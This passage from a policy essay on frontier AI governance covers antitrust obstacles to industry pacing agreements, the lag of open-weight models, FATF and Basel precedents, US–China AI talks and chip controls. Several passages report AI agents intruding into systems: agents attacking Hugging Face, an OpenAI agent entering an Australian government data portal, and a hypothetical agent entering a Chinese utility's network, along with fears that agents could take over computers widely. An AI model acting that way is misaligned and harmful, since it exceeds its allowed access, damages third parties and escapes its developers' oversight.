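| One developer pausing by its own choice | Little, because nobody has agreed to anything |
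| Each developer hiring the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses by all | Uncertain |
| Agreeing to delay or withhold models | High, because a court might condemn it per se |

A 2014 policy statement supports the first row. In it, the Justice Department and the FTC told companies that properly designed sharing of technical information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a useful model for AI, but notes that it does not settle whether companies may coordinate the timing of releases or the pace of development.

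The last two rows draw on a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which Felstead analyses. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause, and other developers would pause work on similar models until somebody found a remedy. Felstead points out that a written commitment, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating would help such a scheme work, but would also make it easier to prosecute because they would help prove that an agreement existed.

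Safety might not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 as a "frontal assault" on the policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic to developers trying to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly hurt people outside the market. But they would still risk years of litigation, including cases brought by state prosecutors, who need not follow federal policy, and by private plaintiffs, who can claim three times their losses.

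Companies have little official guidance on how competitors may collaborate. The outgoing Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines in December 2024. The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026, as the Mercatus Center notes, but had not issued one by July. Companies can ask for an opinion on a specific plan, but Just Security warns that an answer often takes months. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection to joint research if companies formally notify the agencies of it. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that the act would only partly cover an agreement on pace.

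### The calls to coordinate the pace

On 12 September 2026 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that the industry slow down. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, if more capable, could take over computers across the internet. His plan had three steps:

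1. Developers would admit independent evaluators with access like that of employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, calls this a request for an antitrust waiver and says that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the plan within hours.

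Accounts of the waiver's breadth differ. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* calls it narrow, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. A narrower bill, which Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July, covered only the sharing of information about threats, according to Mills's *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

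Antitrust officials of both parties were unimpressed by the request for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leaders from competition. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law was enough. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the division now, offered a meeting to any laboratory with a specific concern. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Washington Monthly, 2026), Hanley and Rao went further and treated the request as a ruse.

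These replies are convincing about joint testing and warnings of attacks, but less so about the slowdown the companies had asked to agree on. Woodward can promise not to prosecute, but he can't stop a customer from suing, and one apparently already has. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust problem* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a newsletter post written with ChatGPT, describes a case filed on 18 September against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company over an alleged pact to slow development. The plaintiff would have to show an actual agreement and measurable harm to consumers, and public statements of support for an essay may prove neither.

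There is also good reason to suspect the leader's motives. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. If every developer slowed by the same proportion, Anthropic would keep its lead. Amodei argues that a leading company can draw others towards better practices, partly because job candidates who turn down its rivals tell them why. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A proposal that benefits its author can still be right, but someone else should then decide the terms.

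Congress could require a slowdown itself. Felstead notes that companies obeying a statute are not conspiring, so the antitrust problem would largely disappear without an exemption. Elected legislators would choose the conditions, and a developer that disliked those conditions couldn't simply leave. Amodei has moved toward this approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), which outlines legislation to limit how far AI systems may develop their own successors and to govern the pace of progress generally. The obstacle is political. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and in November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether an agreed slowdown needs special protection.

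### How long a rule on the leaders can last

A rule that binds only the leading developers loses much of its effect once others can do the same things. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it measured how long it had been since the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's highest-scoring open-weight model, then averaged the gaps.

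Scores on the index are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of those recalculations. This test is generous, and requiring the open-weight model's central score to be higher raises the average lag to six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release on 20 April 2026, above GPT-5 (August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025). On the stricter test, it was about five months behind on its first day, and the lag grew daily until a better open-weight model appeared.

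The true lag is probably longer than four months. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers optimise for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the true gap is almost twice what public tests show, which would be nearly eight months. Closed developers also don't release some of their best models. For hacking skills, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026.

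Open-weight developers take about six months to match a frontier model, which is enough time for some purposes. The partners that received Claude Mythos Preview in April could expect to have until about October or November to repair their software before anyone could download a comparable model. A 30-day government review would also fit, though it would take up a sixth of the time. An international standard would not, because ISO's default timetable is 36 months.

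A slowdown by the leaders alone has the same limit and can delay a capability by at most the length of their lead. Suppose they are six months ahead and halve their pace while everyone else continues as before. A capability they would have reached in six months now takes them twelve, and by then the open-weight developers have it too. Stopping completely would gain no more time, because the others would still reach it in twelve months.

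Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two". That is possible only if the followers slow down too. They might do so without agreeing to, because they learn from the leaders' published research and sometimes train on their models' answers, which is called distillation. If the leaders stopped completely and the followers, with nobody to copy, advanced at half speed, the same capability would take them 24 months, a delay of 18 months. Nobody has measured how much the followers depend on the leaders in this way. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that Amodei wants to combine the slowdown with tighter chip controls and measures against distillation, which would hold the followers back whether or not they accepted the rule.

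## Extending rules to China and to states without frontier developers

Rules will outlast the American developers' lead only if they apply in China, which has the closest competitors, and in the many countries that host chips or use models built elsewhere. Financial regulators faced a similar problem in the 1980s and solved much of it without a treaty.

### How the money-laundering rules spread

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and a year later the FATF published forty recommendations against money laundering. Under these, governments should make laundering a crime and require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The FATF began with 16 members and now has 40, including the United States and China, though it suspended Russia in 2023. The recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed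 to them, most through regional bodies.

The FATF and its regional bodies check compliance through mutual evaluation. Officials from other countries read the laws of the country under review, then visit to interview police, regulators and banks. They score the laws against each recommendation, and separately score how well the system works in practice. A country that does badly usually gets a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" with an action plan, and removes it once a visiting team has confirmed that it made the required changes. The FATF asks all governments to take countermeasures against the few countries on its black list, such as Iran and North Korea.

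Grey-listing carries no fine, but foreign banks may check a listed country's transfers more closely, charge more or close accounts. The IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 emerging and developing economies and estimated that listing cut capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, or about $30 billion in an economy of $400 billion. The estimate is uncertain because a country may be listed when its economy is already in trouble. *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* (Kudrle, 2009) found no consistent effect on banking in the havens named on earlier lists.

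Governments act as though the cost is real. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) found that listed countries were quicker to outlaw terrorist financing, and attributed this largely to pressure from international lenders. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. Countries were much worse at applying these laws than at passing them, and there is no reliable estimate of how much money laundering has fallen.

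The Basel accords on bank capital spread differently. In January 1987 the United States and the United Kingdom agreed on a common minimum for the capital (roughly, the owners' money) that banks must hold against losses. Japan and other financial centres joined within a year, partly because their banks feared losing access to New York and London. The 1988 accord set the minimum at 8% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it, many without a seat on the committee that wrote it, because investors treated it as a sign of sound banking. But the Basel Committee has no grey list, and when its reviewers judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" in 2014, the EU suffered no penalty. The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom have all since postponed parts of the latest version.

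Frontier AI has the kind of gatekeepers that made both schemes work. Most countries that want advanced data centres need chips subject to American law, just as banks everywhere need dollars. The FATF's methods would also transfer quite well to data centres. A data centre that rents out chips has to find out who its customer is and who owns that customer, much as a bank does when it opens an account. Foreign assessors could visit Malaysia and check whether data centres do this and whether anyone investigates when they don't.

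Governments also lack an agreed text on model testing or chip sales that is detailed enough to score countries against, like the one the FATF's members agreed on. The nearest equivalent to the FATF's grey list is the group of five countries that BIS singled out for chip licences in November 2026. In that case, the US government alone writes the standard, assesses the countries and imposes the restrictions.

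The grey list also differs from the chip controls in purpose. A country can get off the grey list by changing its laws and enforcing them, as the UAE did in 2024 and South Africa in 2025, whereas the chip controls apply to a company in Shenzhen because it is Chinese, however it behaves.

China passed a law against money laundering in 2006 and joined the FATF the following year, accepting foreign inspection in return for a say in the rules. This precedent shows that China does not reject outside assessment on principle, though it would probably guard its AI laboratories more closely than its banks.

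### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They signed no treaty on AI, and one of the understandings American officials have described does not appear in writing, so it matters who reported what.

The written part of what the United States and China have agreed dates from their Washington summit. On 26 September, both governments said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Five days earlier, Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) had described the proposal as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security.

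The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* compares the two governments' statements. China's foreign ministry announced a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a China-US AI Dialogue, with the next exchange in November. The White House described similar outcomes but used the term "super intelligence" throughout and said the leaders had agreed to use it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue.

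By mid-November the incident channel was still not operating. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. After the November summit, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said they had agreed "in principle to explore" a mechanism, which is weaker than the promise to establish one.

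At a minimum, officials would have to define an incident and decide who answers the call. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. Deciding who answers may be harder at the moment. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, says in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Beijing sees an internal fight in Washington and doesn't know whom to talk to.

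Xi and Trump met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the official Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. CNA found no mention of chips in China's official summary of the meeting and noted that the White House had not yet published one. 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian report that seems to follow the Chinese version, says Trump wanted wider cooperation on AI.

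Trump's public remarks on global AI rules are mixed. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he again rejected such rules at the summit, while Xi called for cooperation. But Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules and would work on them together. The two statements are compatible if each country writes its own rules and they exchange information about them.

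Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim in a television interview the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, adds that China's foreign ministry named no specific limits on military systems.

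Even if both presidents agreed to exactly what Bessent described, it would restrain their armed forces very little. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then only of major operations. Volný asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warned VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then be involved in name only. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

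It would still go further than the November 2024 agreement, in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the White House put that agreement in writing at the time. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### China's objection and its own organisation

The day after Washington announced the San Francisco Declaration with its Pax Silica partners, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming closed, exclusive groupings, according to VOA. Xi Jinping had made a related complaint in July, when he warned against "new historical injustices" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era*, Ma (2026) reads Xi's attendance as a sign that Beijing now treats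 AI as a pillar of its geopolitical strategy.

China's alternative is a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. It would help developing countries build their own AI capacity and take part in making rules. A headline listed with CRI's *시진핑 주석, 인공지능이 인류의 통제 아래 있도록 해야* (2026), a Korean-language report from Chinese state radio, says the foreign ministry would push for an early start, so the organization was not yet running a year after the proposal.

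An offer of membership and technical help is attractive to a government that Washington has just labelled a diversion risk. But the action plan that China published alongside the proposal discusses risk assessment and testing only in general terms, and sets no threshold that a developer could breach. China's objection to exclusive rules is also less persuasive because China announced its own worldwide licensing scheme for rare earths.

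### Countries that host chips or only use models

A country without a frontier developer may still control land, water, electricity and customs. Malaysia, for example, requires notice of chip exports and plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

Together, these records could reveal missing chips. A site with 4,000 H100s running at full load needs about 5 megawatts for its servers, before cooling. If it reports a steady 2 megawatts, many of the chips must be idle, switched off or somewhere else, and an inspector would have a reason to visit. Malaysia can make these checks more easily than BIS can from Washington. It could use the information to bargain for better licensing terms, or keep it to itself.

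Singapore's government has said it is not obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to take them into account. American officials therefore depend on Singapore's police to act when a false declaration there breaks local law. This gives Singapore some influence, but not enough to keep it off BIS's list of diversion risks.

Brazil has courted investment from both sides. In December 2025 TikTok, created by the Chinese company ByteDance, announced a large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará. If TikTok used the site's American chips only to recommend videos, the November rule's exemption for recommender systems could apply, though shipping the chips to Brazil would normally still require a licence. Brazil's government would have no formal role in deciding whether the exemption applied or whether to grant the licence.

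Countries that host few chips have less to bargain with. A ministry in Chile that builds a service on an American model can lose access to the model overnight, as customers everywhere did in June. The ministry can ask for a notice period in its contract or keep an open-weight model ready as a substitute. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so each abrupt American restriction makes China's developers look like a safer choice. This gives the US government a practical reason to consult users before it cuts them off.

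### Three months to tell Australia

An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government data portal in June 2026, and Australia was not notified until September. Australia is an American ally with its own AI safety institute, so a country with weaker connections could easily have waited longer.

No general cross-border duty required an earlier warning. The EU's code of practice requires reports to the European AI Office. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state agency, usually within 15 days, but it defines those incidents mostly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. Australian law generally requires the organisation that suffers a breach to report it, which the organisation can't do if it hasn't noticed the intrusion.

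A duty on the developer would help only once the developer knew what its agent had done. OpenAI may not have understood this for some of the three months, so a useful rule would also require developers to keep and review records of what their agents do online. The deadline could then start when the developer discovers what happened.

The same gap could be dangerous between rivals. If an American company's agent entered a Chinese power utility's network during a training run, engineers in Beijing would see an attack from American servers. The US government could not tell them it was an accident until the company reported it, which might take months under present rules. Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times about a similar hypothetical case, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. A hotline between governments therefore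 needs domestic rules that require companies to report such incidents.

After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, Soviet authorities said nothing publicly until radiation set off alarms in Sweden. Governments adopted a treaty on early notification five months later. AI incidents may not create the same pressure, because an agent's intrusion can look like ordinary network traffic and the victim may never learn of it.

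This doesn't require a treaty. Most countries, including China, have a national computer emergency team that already receives warnings about hacking from abroad. The six companies in the White House Accord could promise to tell the affected organisation and its national team within three days of discovering an intrusion. Their lawyers would probably resist, since a prompt admission could become evidence in a lawsuit. Legislators could reduce that problem by limiting how courts may use such warnings.

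### Rules made without the people they affect

Most people who live under these rules had no part in making them. A Malaysian engineer, for example, did not vote for the US president whose officials decide whether her employer can buy chips. She also did not choose the executives at frontier developers who decide how much risk from their models is acceptable, though an accident could harm her.

One reply is that licensing or testing that prevents a catastrophe protects Malaysia as well as America. This is a serious argument for tests of biological risk, which serve nearly everyone. It is weaker for rules meant to keep one country ahead, because that country gets most of the benefit while others share the burden.

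Governments outside the United States have little choice about accepting a rule if refusing means losing access to dollars or advanced computing, even though Malaysia could buy Chinese chips and no country has to follow the FATF. The FATF drew this complaint in 2000, when it began naming non-members that had never agreed to its standards. It later moved towards evaluation through regional bodies in which those countries take part, and compliance with its rules continued to spread, so consultation did not make the rules unworkable in this case.

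Some banks found it cheaper to drop customers in poor countries than to check them, which hurt migrants sending money home. Some governments used the FATF's recommendations on terrorist financing as an excuse to restrict charities. The FATF has revised its guidance on both problems, but the people affected had little influence over the original text.

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane judge an international body by whether it avoids serious injustice, does more good than any feasible alternative, follows its own stated purposes and gives outsiders enough information to contest its decisions. They do not require it to meet the standards of a democratic state. The secret American criteria for reviewing frontier models do badly on this test, even if they are sensible. BIS's chip rule does somewhat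 better because BIS published it and invited comments. Taking a share of Nvidia's revenue from sales to China makes it harder to believe that security is the only purpose of the controls.

Giving every country an equal vote would not automatically fix this. Governments do not always represent the people most at risk, and a body that needed the consent of 190 governments might never agree on a test. A more modest reform would give affected countries published criteria, reasons for decisions that go against them, and a way to appeal. The United States could offer all of this and keep its final say over American exports.

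### Signs of spread and signs of division

The Basel and FATF rules started in small groups of countries and spread to others. CoCom, the Western export-control group, also started small, in 1949, but it remained a bloc until it closed in 1994 because its purpose was to keep technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. Russia joined its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, only after the Cold War. A group formed to exclude a rival cannot admit that rival without losing its purpose, so rules about conduct are more likely to spread than rules about who may buy technology.

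Some developments would show which way frontier AI is going:

| Subject | Sign that rules are spreading | Sign that blocs are hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Countries accept results from each other's laboratories | Each side accepts only its own |
| Incidents | Officials use the US–China channel for a real warning | Governments keep learning of incidents late or from the press |
| Chips | BIS removes a country from its list after the country improves its controls | Washington names more countries and Beijing retaliates |
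| Membership | States join bodies led by either side | Joining one body costs a state its place in another |

At the end of 2026, most signs suggest that countries are forming separate blocs on chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule. AsiaOne reports that Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s as China builds its own chip industry, though he has an interest in presenting American policy as generous. According to CNA, the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China. An analyst CNA quotes expects Beijing to treat that as a red line.

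China also cooperates with the United States and its allies on AI. In 2024 the United States and China each co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI. In late November 2026 the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers jointly called for international rules on military AI and continued dialogue on export controls, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report that relays the South China Morning Post. The Dutch minister also opposed an American bill to tighten controls on chip-making equipment, and said his country should decide its own export controls. The Netherlands already restricts some of ASML's sales to China, so it is cooperating with Washington without fully joining a bloc.

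Both outcomes could also happen at once. Washington and Beijing might warn each other about runaway agents while refusing to trade chips, much as the United States and the Soviet Union kept a hotline through decades of export controls. A shared rule is more likely to start with incident reporting, because neither government has to give up an advantage to learn that an intrusion was an accident.
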